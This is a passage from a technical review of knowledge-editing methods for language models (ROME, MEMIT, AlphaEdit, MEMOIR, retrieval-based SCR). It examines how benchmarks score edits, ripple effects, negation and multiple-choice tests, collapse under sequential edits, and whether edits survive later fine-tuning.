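| From cutting the answer at the correct length to letting the model stop | Question only | 95.4% → 47.8% | 88.6% → 46.1% |
| From cutting the answer at the correct length to letting the model stop | Instructions and question | 78.3% → 55.6% | 70.4% → 52.9% |

Cutting off the answer inflated the scores more than teacher forcing did. When edited models could generate until they stopped on their own, they often gave the right answer and then contradicted it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated Röntgen's name several times. The grading prompt that Gu and colleagues adopted from this study counts such repetition as an error, so part of the drop in scores probably reflects models that produce the new fact but fail to stop. That is still a problem for users, but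 a different one from failing to learn the fact.

Even with realistic scoring, these tests show only that the model connects a subject with a new object in questions similar to the one used for the edit. They can't show whether anything else in the model changed.

### Testing consequences

If a fact changes, others have to change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits, which tests for such changes within two steps of the edited fact. In their example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark's six criteria then lead to questions like these:

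| Criterion | Question | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | The answer includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
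| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is a correct answer under Prince's full name too |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson is still his sister |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

The consequences of an invented fact aren't always clear. The benchmark treats Prince's mother as unaffected, but under one of its own logical rules siblings share a mother, so Carminowe's mother would also be Prince's. A model could fail such a question by resolving the conflict differently from the benchmark.

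Cohen and colleagues separated failures on an edit's consequences from other failures by counting only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Under these restrictions, ROME, MEMIT and an earlier method called MEND had average accuracies between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting, which raised those averages. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question beat ROME by 29 points on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

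In samples of 200 wrong answers per model, models edited with ROME gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. In the rest, they named something unrelated or avoided answering, for example by calling the answer "a mystery". A wrong answer about a consequence of the edit therefore shows that the edit did not spread properly, but it usually does not show that the model still uses the old fact.

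#### Questions with several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, test longer chains. One of their questions asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Answering it takes three facts, two of which they edited:

| Step | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Who created WALL-E? | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Who employed that person? | Pixar | University of Glasgow (already stored) |
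| Where is the employer's headquarters? | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The model has to combine the two new facts with one it already had, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. The benchmark includes only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J can recall individually. The scoring is also lenient, because the model needs to answer only one of each chain's three differently worded questions correctly.

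In 2023, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly before editing. After editing, it answered 7.4% correctly with ROME and 7.0% with MEMIT, although it could recall 88.3% and 96.2% of the edited facts individually. Part of the original 40.5% may not have involved the steps in the chain, because the model might have stored the link between WALL-E and Emeryville directly from its training text. Editing changed the right answer to Beijing, which no text links with WALL-E.

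The comparison by Huang and colleagues avoids this difficulty. Their edits corrected real errors, so the right answer to each longer question was the same before and after editing. On questions with two to six steps, most methods that change the weights left models scoring below the unedited ones. These edits often failed to support reasoning and also made models lose correct answers they had given before. Putting the fact in the prompt instead helped slightly.

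One possible cause is that ROME's edits act at the subject's name, but "University of Glasgow" never appears in the WALL-E question. The model has to work out the employer internally, perhaps only after the edited layer. Writing out the steps puts the name into the text, where it can trigger the edit. Consistent with this, writing out the steps raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9% but did not help the unedited model. The edited model still scored far below the unedited one.

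Storing the edits outside the weights worked better. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-J split each question into steps and check each tentative answer against a list of edits. This method scored 38.9% when the list held the edits for one question. The score fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions, because the system had to find the right edits among many others.

These results are old, but the problem has persisted. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest kind of ripple effect, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) studies how ROME-style edits fail when the edited fact is the first or second step in answering a question. AlphaEdit also mostly failed on implications in the tests by Slocum and colleagues.

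A correct final answer doesn't prove that the edit replaced the old fact either, since a model can reach it through a wrong intermediate step or by luck. *PokeMQA* (2023) counts a question as solved only if the final answer and every intermediate answer are right. This catches wrong intermediate steps, but it requires the model to write out its steps, and edits work best when it does.

### Testing meaning with negation and true or false

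A model can fail a long question because it reasons poorly, so *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that need almost no reasoning. In its main example, the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit changes this to "English". A model that has learned the new fact should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

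They also trained the model on a negated edit, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". Across the four combinations of edit and query, "English" is the wanted answer when both or neither contain "not", and the wrong answer when only one does. In a separate test, they asked the model whether the statement that her mother tongue is English was true or false.

They applied 2,000 edits per dataset with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the nine methods on Llama 3 8B. The first four rows show how often the model gave the edit's object ("English" in the example), and the last row shows how often it judged the new fact true.

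| Edit and query | Multi-CounterFact | zsRE | Wiki-CounterFact | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit "is", query "is" | 95.6–98.4% | 93.6–96.4% | 65.1–78.3% | 77.9–96.7% |
| Edit "is", query "is not" | 66.9–76.7% | 83.0–88.6% | 4.2–8.2% | 52.4–64.9% |
| Edit "is not", query "is not" | 96.0–97.8% | 93.6–95.7% | 59.4–73.8% | 77.2–95.9% |
| Edit "is not", query "is" | 75.6–86.4% | 81.9–91.9% | 34.2–55.8% | 67.3–81.8% |
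| True or false | 46.1–76.5% | 60.0–70.9% | 45.8–65.8% | 16.3–34.2% |

On three of the datasets, the word "not" made surprisingly little difference. Models edited to store that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English usually still gave English as the answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits exploit a shortcut from the name to the new word and barely use the words between them. They also claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but this is too strong. On Wiki-CounterFact, models edited with "is" gave the new object after "is not" at most 8.2% of the time, roughly as expected from a successful edit, although the reversed edit still did badly there.

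The structure of the model explains part of the result. Both queries are identical up to "Darrieux", so the edited matrix receives the same key and writes the same value both times, and only later computation can account for "not". The same limitation applies to "French" in the unedited model, but Liu and colleagues did not report how often that model completes "is not" with "French". If it does so 70% of the time, the edited fact behaves much like a fact from pretraining, but if it almost never does, the edit is worse.

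#### How far to trust the true-or-false scores

The true-or-false test partly deals with this problem, because the researchers excluded questions to which the unedited model answered neither "true" nor "false". They also excluded statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit. But by their description, a statement that the model judged true before the edit and false after it still counted as a failure, which biases the scores downwards.

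The test also needs matching false statements. Without them, a general shift towards answering "true" or "false" would make an edit look better or worse than it is. Qwen2.5 7B edited with the EMMET method produced the new answer for only 38.2% of the MQuAKE facts, but judged 74.1% of the new statements true. The other eight methods scored between 11.9% and 16.8% on the same true-or-false test. A general leaning towards "true" would explain EMMET's score more easily than unusually deep editing.

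### Making the old and new answers compete

None of these tests makes the model choose directly between the old and new answers. Gu and colleagues do this with a multiple-choice question. In one case, the unedited Llama 3 8B gives "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit replaces this with the correct answer, John Russell Hind. The question then offers the edited model both names. Another version adds an option for being uncertain.

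If a model writes "John Russell Hind" in answer to an open-ended question but doesn't choose that name from the options, the researchers call this surface compliance. They tested AlphaEdit, their own UltraEdit, and RLEdit, which learns to edit through reinforcement learning.

| Model | New answer when asked openly | New answer chosen from the options |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
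| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit raised the share of new answers by 54 percentage points in open questions but by only eight in multiple choice. UltraEdit raised it by 40 points in open questions and four in multiple choice. In another of the study's comparisons, models edited with either method chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did and were more often uncertain. AlphaEdit did much better, with a gain of 46 points in multiple choice. Surface compliance is a serious problem for RLEdit and UltraEdit, but the study's general claim that high scores hide unchanged beliefs fits AlphaEdit poorly.

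#### Adding evidence to the question

Gu and colleagues next placed short passages before the question. The unedited model itself wrote those that supported its old answer. Other passages supported the new answer, supported a third answer that was not among the options, or had nothing to do with the question. These are the percentages of new answers with the relevant kinds of passage:

| Model | No passage | Supports old answer | Supports new answer | Supports a third answer |
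|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

AlphaEdit's drop from 79.4% to 5.9% shows how easily a passage can overturn an edit. It is weaker evidence that the old fact survived in the weights, because the passage supplies that fact. A model with no stored knowledge of Aubert might also choose him after reading that he discovered the asteroid. The table does suggest that editing with AlphaEdit made the model more dependent on its context, since it followed passages for either answer more closely than the unedited model did. Passages supporting a third answer also made edited models choose "uncertain" more often. Irrelevant passages distracted the AlphaEdit model much less than the unedited model.

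#### What repeated edits leave behind

The last experiment edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first writing in the correct answers, then replacing them with false ones, and then restoring the correct ones. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the answer from the latest round in 79.4%, 56.6% and 56.8% of cases, respectively. If the third round had fully undone the second, the score should have returned to about 79%. Between the first and third rounds, the score fell from 41.9% to 27.8% with RLEdit and from 37.3% to 34.2% with UltraEdit.

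Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to a residue that conflicting edits leave in the weights. This is plausible, but by the third round the model had also been through 3,000 edits instead of 1,000. Editing 1,000 unrelated facts in the second round might have caused a similar loss. That test would show how much of the loss comes from the conflict and how much from the number of edits.

### Whether the edit or the model is weak

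A defender of an editing method could argue that small language models are bad at negation and multiple choice anyway, so failing these tests is weak evidence about the edit. This objection has some merit for the negation results, which have no unedited baseline. The low scores on Wiki-CounterFact show that the models can sometimes take "not" into account, but not how they would treat facts from pretraining in the other three datasets.

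General weakness is a much less convincing explanation for the multiple-choice results, where RLEdit and UltraEdit gained little despite their large gains on open questions. The unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when a passage supported that answer, so the model could handle the format. Changing the order of the options made little difference to its choices. AlphaEdit's success on the same model shows that an edited model can pass.

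Unedited controls don't rule out the possibility that thousands of edits damaged the model as a whole. If the edited Llama has become worse at judging any statement, its poor judgement of Darrieux's mother tongue may have nothing to do with how well it stores that fact. A tester can check this by asking the edited model the same kinds of question about unedited facts. If it handles negation well for those but badly for the edited facts, the edits to those particular facts are at fault. If it does badly on both, comparing it with the original model shows whether editing made it worse. None of these studies reports that full comparison for negation or multiple choice.

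### Using elicitation to look for the old answer

All the tests so far can show that the new fact is poorly integrated. To find out whether the old fact survives, the tester can try to elicit it as knowledge that the model stores but does not state. If the model answers "French" without being given that answer, the edit suppressed the old fact without removing it. This would not be surprising, since ROME can successfully edit a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of the original.

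Some methods for diagnosing recall failures can also test whether an edit replaced the old fact, particularly repeated sampling, thinking and truncated source passages. Multiple choice and first-token cueing are less suitable because they reveal some or all of the old answer, as are the passages Gu and colleagues used, which state it outright. With any of these methods, the tester has to check whether a model that never stored the old answer would produce it just as often.

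An edited model may give the old answer by guessing. "Danielle Darrieux" sounds French, so a model with no record of her mother tongue might well answer "French". A fair control is to ask the same questions about invented people with similar names. If the edited model answers "French" much more often for Darrieux than for them, it has probably kept some information about her. Old answers to longer questions also need caution, because a model that still answers "Emeryville" may have stored the city's connection with WALL-E separately from the fact about the film's creator.

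Failing to elicit the old answer is weaker evidence than succeeding, because the tester may not have found the right prompt. It isn't always a fault if the model can still give the old answer, since an outdated fact can be correct for an earlier year. The old answer is a problem if it was never true or if the edit was meant to make it unavailable.

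## What edits do to other knowledge and abilities

An edit can store the new fact and still damage unrelated facts and skills. Locate-then-edit methods change a matrix that the model uses for every token, so no edit affects only one subject. In 2024, Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues reported that edits improving a model's factual accuracy often weakened its reasoning and question answering. They proposed RECT, which limits how much an edit can change the weights. In the same year, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited models repeatedly with ROME and MEMIT and found that forgetting came in two stages, a gradual decline and then a sudden collapse.

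### Why a small change can do disproportionate harm

A vector of 4,096 numbers can vary in 4,096 independent directions, but on ordinary text a model's vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ren, Song and colleagues call this dimensional collapse and argue that it makes models fragile when edited (*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, 2026).

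To measure it, they collect the vectors that one layer produces for $n$ samples of text and subtract the average. A singular value decomposition then gives a set of directions $u_k$, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$ that measures how much the vectors vary along it. The usual size of the signal in direction $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit changes a vector by $\Delta h$, the part of the change along $u_k$ is $c_k = u_k^\top \Delta h$. Dividing its size by the usual signal gives the relative change:

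$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

When $R_k$ is far below 1, the edit hardly matters in that direction. At 1, the change is as large as the signal. Suppose that $n$ is 10,000 and an edit pushes equally hard in two directions:

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value $\sigma_k$ | 1,000 | 1 |
| Usual signal $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ | 10 | 0.01 |
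| Change $\lvert c_k\rvert$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relative change $R_k$ | 0.01 | 10 |

The same push adds 1% to the strong signal but is much larger than the weak one. ROME's formula doesn't prevent this, because it limits the total change to the layer's outputs regardless of how large the signal in each output direction usually is. The contrast is far greater in real models. At layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the singular values range from about 4,900 down to 0.00004.

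Repeated edits can add up. In the worst case, $T$ edits all push the same way along a weak direction, and the relative change is about $T$ times that of a single edit. If each edit instead pushed randomly one way or the other along that direction, 100 edits would typically produce about ten times the change of one.

The argument assumes that the vectors vary this unevenly, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay fixed as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues found good support for the unevenness in every model they measured, but they also found that the directions can soon shift. They scored how closely the ten strongest directions at layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B stayed aligned with the originals, where 1 is perfect alignment. With ROME, the score was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.005 after 100. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.996 after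 100. Weaker directions drifted much sooner, sometimes after one edit. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that real damage can exceed what the formula predicts.

The theory is proposed as a falsifiable hypothesis. It doesn't assume that weak directions carry important information or that edits push especially hard in them. A large $R_k$ indicates a risk, but the model may still behave normally.

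#### How well the measurements support it

Ren and colleagues tested whether larger relative changes correlate with worse performance as edits accumulate. For ROME, the rank correlations were between −0.86 and −0.91 on all four measures of editing quality. For MEMIT, they were strong on three of the four, and for AlphaEdit, no correlation was statistically significant. These figures are weak evidence that the distortion causes the decline, because anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with a decline over the same edits.

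The sizes of the relative changes are also hard to interpret. After one AlphaEdit edit, the average $R_k$ at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B was 20.9, but a single direction with a value of about 81,000 accounts for nearly all of that, and the other 4,095 average about 1.1. A direction in which the model produces almost no signal could have an enormous relative change without consequence.

There may also be a problem with the measurements, because some of the change they show may not come from the edits. In Llama 2 13B, four different editing methods all appear to change the vectors at layer 30 by an average of 9.36 or 9.37, but at layer 35 by only 0.02 to 0.12. Different edits are unlikely to have nearly identical effects, and a change as large as the one at layer 30 should still be visible five layers later. The drift in the strongest directions is better evidence for the geometric account, because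 it differs between ROME and AlphaEdit in the same way as their performance does.

### Weight edits compared with retrieval

Even if the theory is wrong about the mechanism, the damage is real. Ren and colleagues measured it by letting edited models generate answers freely and having another language model grade them. The grader agreed with people on 96% of 250 sampled cases. For comparison, they included SCR, which leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves stored text when it is relevant to a question. All three developers of SCR are among the study's five authors, so they had an interest in the outcome, although they describe SCR as a reference point rather than a direct competitor.

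The table shows results on zsRE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before answering. The number before each arrow is for single edits, and the number after is for sequential editing. MEND trains a separate network to predict the weight change. WISE writes edits into added weights, and GRACE stores replacement hidden states that it uses only for prompts very close to an edited one.

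| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 → 1 | 42 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 18.0 → 0 |
| RECT | 37 → 0 | 35 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 16.0 → 0 |
| MEND | 36 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 10.5 → 0 | 15.5 → 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 → 46 | 24 → 35 | 13.5 → 8 | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| WISE | 8 → 2 | 5 → 2 | 3 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 |
| GRACE | 31 → 38 | 3 → 3 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
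| SCR | 85 → 90 | 84 → 90 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 41.9 → 45.3 |

The locality scores are low for every method partly because the unedited model scores only 15.5%. The column evidently counts correct answers to unrelated questions, few of which the model could answer before editing. The model lost about half of those correct answers with AlphaEdit, which scores 8%, and about four-fifths after a single ROME edit.

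Other models show much the same order. These are the efficacy scores on zsRE after sequential editing, with single-edit scores before the arrow for the two larger models:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 57.4 → 0.5 | 68.5 → 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32.6 → 0 | not reported |
| AlphaEdit | near 0 | near 0 | 69.5 | 37.7 → 28.1 | not reported |
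| WISE | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 → 15.1 | 5.4 → 2.8 |
| GRACE | 49.0 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 47.8 → 47.4 | 58.3 → 58.8 |
| SCR | 80.7 | 88.4 | 84.4 | 70.4 → 68.8 | 49.3 → 85.4 |

AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on its settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, a weak penalty on the size of the weight change gave 86.6% efficacy for single edits but 37.2% for sequential ones. A penalty ten times as strong gave 65.0% for single edits and 66.7% for sequential ones. So a maintainer who tunes the method on single edits may choose a setting that does poorly on sequential edits.

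SCR can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. On a set of counterfactual edits to Llama 2 7B, its locality score fell from 29.7% to 11.6%, presumably because it put irrelevant text in front of those questions. A stricter test measured how many unrelated answers stayed the same, token for token. After sequential editing, GRACE preserved all of them, SCR 46% and AlphaEdit 1.3%. Many of the altered answers may differ only in wording, but anyone who needs unrelated outputs to stay fixed would need a method other than SCR.

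The damage is clearer when the edits are events. An event contains several facts, so adding even one event changes the weights several times. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B answers 56.7% of the unrelated questions in the event dataset correctly. After one event, this accuracy (locality) was 23.4% with ROME and 40.6% with AlphaEdit. After sequential editing, it was 0% with ROME, 20.0% with AlphaEdit and 50.9% with SCR.

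### From gradual decline to collapse

Efficacy on Llama 3.1 8B at different points in a sequence of zsRE edits shows how suddenly some methods fail:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 84% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Whole dataset | 0% | 0% | 69% |

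The model edited with MEMIT collapsed with little warning. Its score after 500 edits was only eight points lower than after one edit, but by 1,000 edits the model was useless. A maintainer who checked only whether recent edits had worked could easily miss the coming collapse.

Ren and colleagues also added SCR's retrieval to models they had already edited. Comparing these with the unedited model helps isolate the effect of the edits, because both receive the same kind of help and differ mainly in their weights. After 100 edits, ROME's model scored zero even with the relevant text in its prompt, so it had lost the ability to use an answer it was given. AlphaEdit's model could still repeat supplied facts after the whole dataset, with 81.9% efficacy compared with 84.4% for the unedited model. But it was much worse at reasoning from them, with 26.8% portability compared with 46.4%.

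#### Medical edits

*Beyond Memorization* provides a check from another group, on harder material. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, took questions from medical examinations that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the correct answers, and then tested general abilities. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Unedited | MEMIT, 50 edits | AlphaEdit, 50 edits | AlphaEdit, 100 edits |
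|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 26.2% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 51.9% | 0% | 50.1% | 48.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.9% | 0% | 76.7% | 76.5% |

HellaSwag questions have four options, so 26.2% is about what guessing would achieve. The MEMIT models had begun to write random punctuation. ROME caused similar damage to a smaller Llama model within 50 edits, whether the edits inserted bare answers, textbook passages or explanations the model had generated itself. Collapse therefore seems to depend more on the editing method than on the form of the new knowledge.

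The number of edits it takes to break a model varies with the model and the kind of edit. MEMIT broke Llama 3.1 8B within 50 medical edits, but the same model withstood more than 500 zsRE edits. After 50 medical edits with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B still scored 65.9% in mathematics, down from 81.9%, but its score fell to 1.1% after 100.

AlphaEdit preserved general abilities well but did more harm close to the edited subject. After 100 medical edits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.5 points on the medical parts of MMLU, a broad examination benchmark, and 3.3 points on the rest. Qwen2.5 7B lost 28.3 points on the medical parts, even though its mathematics score rose slightly. Testing that model only on general abilities would have made the edits look safe.

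Chen and colleagues also report that single edits often corrupt existing medical knowledge. They selected questions that each model had answered correctly, and in one of their two datasets Llama 3.1 8B still answered 61.6% of them correctly after a ROME edit, 64.8% after MEMIT and 86.7% after AlphaEdit. But it answered only 80.7% correctly with GRACE, which changes no weights and should rarely affect unrelated questions. So some of the loss probably comes from retesting the model with a different prompt, since it may have got some questions right by luck the first time. Retesting the unedited model would have shown how much of the loss the edits caused.

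### What happens to reasoning

Mathematics problems are a good test of collateral damage because their answers do not depend on the edited facts. Ren and colleagues gave the edited DeepSeek model five sets of competition-style problems, on which the unedited model averaged 53.5%:

| Method | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7% | 0% |
| RECT | 45.1% | 0.03% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% |
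| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% |

RECT's score after ten edits is doubtful because most of the drop comes from one problem set, AMC, where the reported score may be a copying error. That score, 33.02, is identical to RECT's score on another set. On the other four sets, RECT lost an average of only 1.5 points.

AlphaEdit also preserved most of the model's performance on three broader tests of science, reasoning and general knowledge, where the average score fell from 54.2% to 52.9% after 100 edits. With ROME, the average fell to zero. The tests are multiple choice, so a model that had forgotten the material would still guess some answers correctly. A score of zero therefore indicates that the model no longer gave usable answers.

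A model whose reasoning survives an edit can use it to abandon the edited answer. In one case, Ren and colleagues edited the DeepSeek model to place the star Tau Herculis in the constellation "Hornax". The model began with the new word, but then took Hornax to be the star's name and gave the constellation as Hercules, the original answer. After an edit naming Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, it wrote "Dagobert?", rejected that answer, and settled on Clovis I, which is neither the new answer nor the traditional one, Oedipus. Unedited models can also invent facts while reasoning, but here the invention started from the edit.

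These are selected cases, and Ren and colleagues don't report how often each kind occurs. The edits were also absurd, so the model was reasoning sensibly when it refused to accept the Persian king Darius III as the spouse of Atreus, a figure from Greek myth. A true correction would conflict with much less of what the model knows, so it might survive more often.

### Paying at editing time or at answering time

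Changing a model's weights is slow, but the edited model answers as fast as before. Retrieval stores new facts quickly but makes answers slower. In Ren and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit, which changes the weights, took 14.07 seconds per edit, and the edited model took 0.83 seconds per answer. SCR, which uses retrieval, took almost no time to store a fact but 1.75 seconds per answer with 1,000 facts stored, mainly because it has to search those facts and read a longer prompt.

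At those speeds, AlphaEdit's faster answers make up for its editing time after about 15 questions per edit. A thousand edits take nearly four hours, so making up that time takes about 15,000 questions. A busy public service would pass that number quickly, while an internal tool with frequent updates and few users might never reach it. This calculation doesn't account for wrong answers, and SCR gives far fewer of them in this benchmark.

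### Side memories

The case for editing is stronger than the collapse of ROME and MEMIT suggests. Ren and colleagues say that their results don't justify rejecting weight edits altogether, and AlphaEdit shows that constraining the weight change can prevent most of the damage to general abilities for at least a hundred edits, though RECT's simpler limit was not enough to do so. Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the edits in a side memory, a separate set of weights that the model uses only when a question concerns an edited fact.

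*MEMOIR* describes a method of this kind. It adds a second matrix $W_m$, initially all zeros, beside the original feed-forward matrix $W_0$ in one layer. For each edit, the method finds the largest numbers in the vector entering the layer and uses their positions to select a subset of the columns of $W_m$ (4,096 of 14,336 in Llama 3 8B). A fixed shuffle of the positions moves the changes away from the columns that the largest numbers feed into, where changes would be more likely to disturb existing knowledge. Training then changes only the selected columns, and the method stores the selection as a fingerprint of the edit.

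When a new question arrives, the method computes its fingerprint and finds the edit whose fingerprint overlaps with it most. If $a$ is the vector entering the layer, $M$ the mask that keeps only the entries selected for that edit, and $\tau$ a threshold, the output is

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} W_0\,a + W_m\,(M \odot a) & \text{if the overlap is at least } \tau, \\ W_0\,a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

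Paraphrases usually produce similar fingerprints, so they find the right edit. For an unrelated question, the second line of the formula applies and the model computes exactly what it did before editing. These are the results after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| AlphaEdit | 84% | 77% | 56% |
| WISE | 66% | 64% | 100% |
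| GRACE | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 94% | 85% | 100% |

After 15,000 edits, MEMOIR still scored 87%, 78% and 98%. Most of the protection comes from deciding when to use the memory. Removing that decision lowered locality after 1,000 edits from 100% to 68%. Writing to separate columns mainly protects earlier edits from later ones. After 1,000 edits, the model still got about 90% of the first hundred right, compared with 71% for AlphaEdit.

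Single edits look almost harmless in the MEMOIR study. Locality after one edit to Llama 3 was 96% with ROME, 98% with MEMIT and 100% with AlphaEdit. But Ren and colleagues found that a single ROME edit to a similar model halved the number of correct answers to unrelated questions. Different scoring methods may explain much of the difference. MEMOIR's measures follow those of WISE, which Ren and colleagues describe as using teacher forcing. WISE scored 66% efficacy in the MEMOIR study, but about 3% when Ren and colleagues let the model answer freely.

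Differences in scoring cannot explain every disagreement between studies. AlphaEdit failed completely on Mistral 7B in Ren and colleagues' tests, but in the MEMOIR study it still had 85% efficacy and 68% locality on a Mistral 7B model after 1,000 edits. A broken model would not keep 68% of its answers to unrelated questions under any scoring method, so the settings or model versions must have differed as well.

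MEMOIR's efficacy would probably also be lower in free generation. Its high locality is easier to believe, because a side memory that stays switched off cannot affect the answer. That protection depends on recognising which questions concern an edit, as SCR's retriever must also do. MEMOIR changes only one layer, and its developers acknowledge that this may be too little for knowledge that requires broader changes to the model.

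## Whether edited and deleted facts stay that way

Developers usually change a model again after it has been edited. They may fine-tune it for a new task or round its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and either step can undo the edit. If an added fact is lost, the user gets a wrong answer again. Restoring a deleted fact can be worse, because someone may be trying to recover it.

### Edits under later fine-tuning

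In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, fine-tuned them on unrelated data (mostly common-sense questions), and tested the edits again. Their 254 configurations differed in the model, the dataset, the number of edits and the type of fine-tuning. The table shows efficacy on zsRE for some of them. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights.

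| Model and method | Edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 100 | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1,000 | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
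| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the efficacy of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2 from 93.23% to 50.45%. The paper calls this the largest decrease, but full fine-tuning caused a larger one in the same model. Huang and colleagues found that an unedited Llama 2 7B can score about 50% on common editing datasets, so the fine-tuned model could be close to having no edits at all.

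On Llama 2, fine-tuning weakened AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits, AlphaEdit lost 35.4 points after LoRA and MEMIT lost 9.7. On GPT-J with 1,000 edits, the two methods lost almost the same amount, and full fine-tuning hardly affected either. The researchers suggest that GPT-J's slightly larger feed-forward matrices protect it, but they did not test this. Oddly, full fine-tuning damaged edits the most on Llama 2 and the least on GPT-J. The runs may have changed the weights by different amounts, which would make it hard to say that one type of fine-tuning is safer for edits than another.

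#### Counting edits that flip

Average efficacy can hide changes in individual edits, because some edits start to work only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues therefore define an edit flip ratio:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}.$$

Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 18 of those 90 fail, and 4 of the 10 that had failed now work. The flip ratio is 18/90, or 20%, while efficacy falls by only 14 points, from 90% to 76%.

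The highest ratio in the paper is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J after LoRA. Some of the other ratios cannot be right. For the same edits after DoRA, a variant of LoRA, the paper reports that no edits flipped even though efficacy fell by 66 points. On CounterFact, it reports that 22.39% of 10,000 MEMIT edits flipped while efficacy fell by only 4.76 points from 99.10%. That would mean about 2,200 edits stopped working, and only the 90 that had failed at first could have started working, so efficacy should have fallen by at least 21 points.

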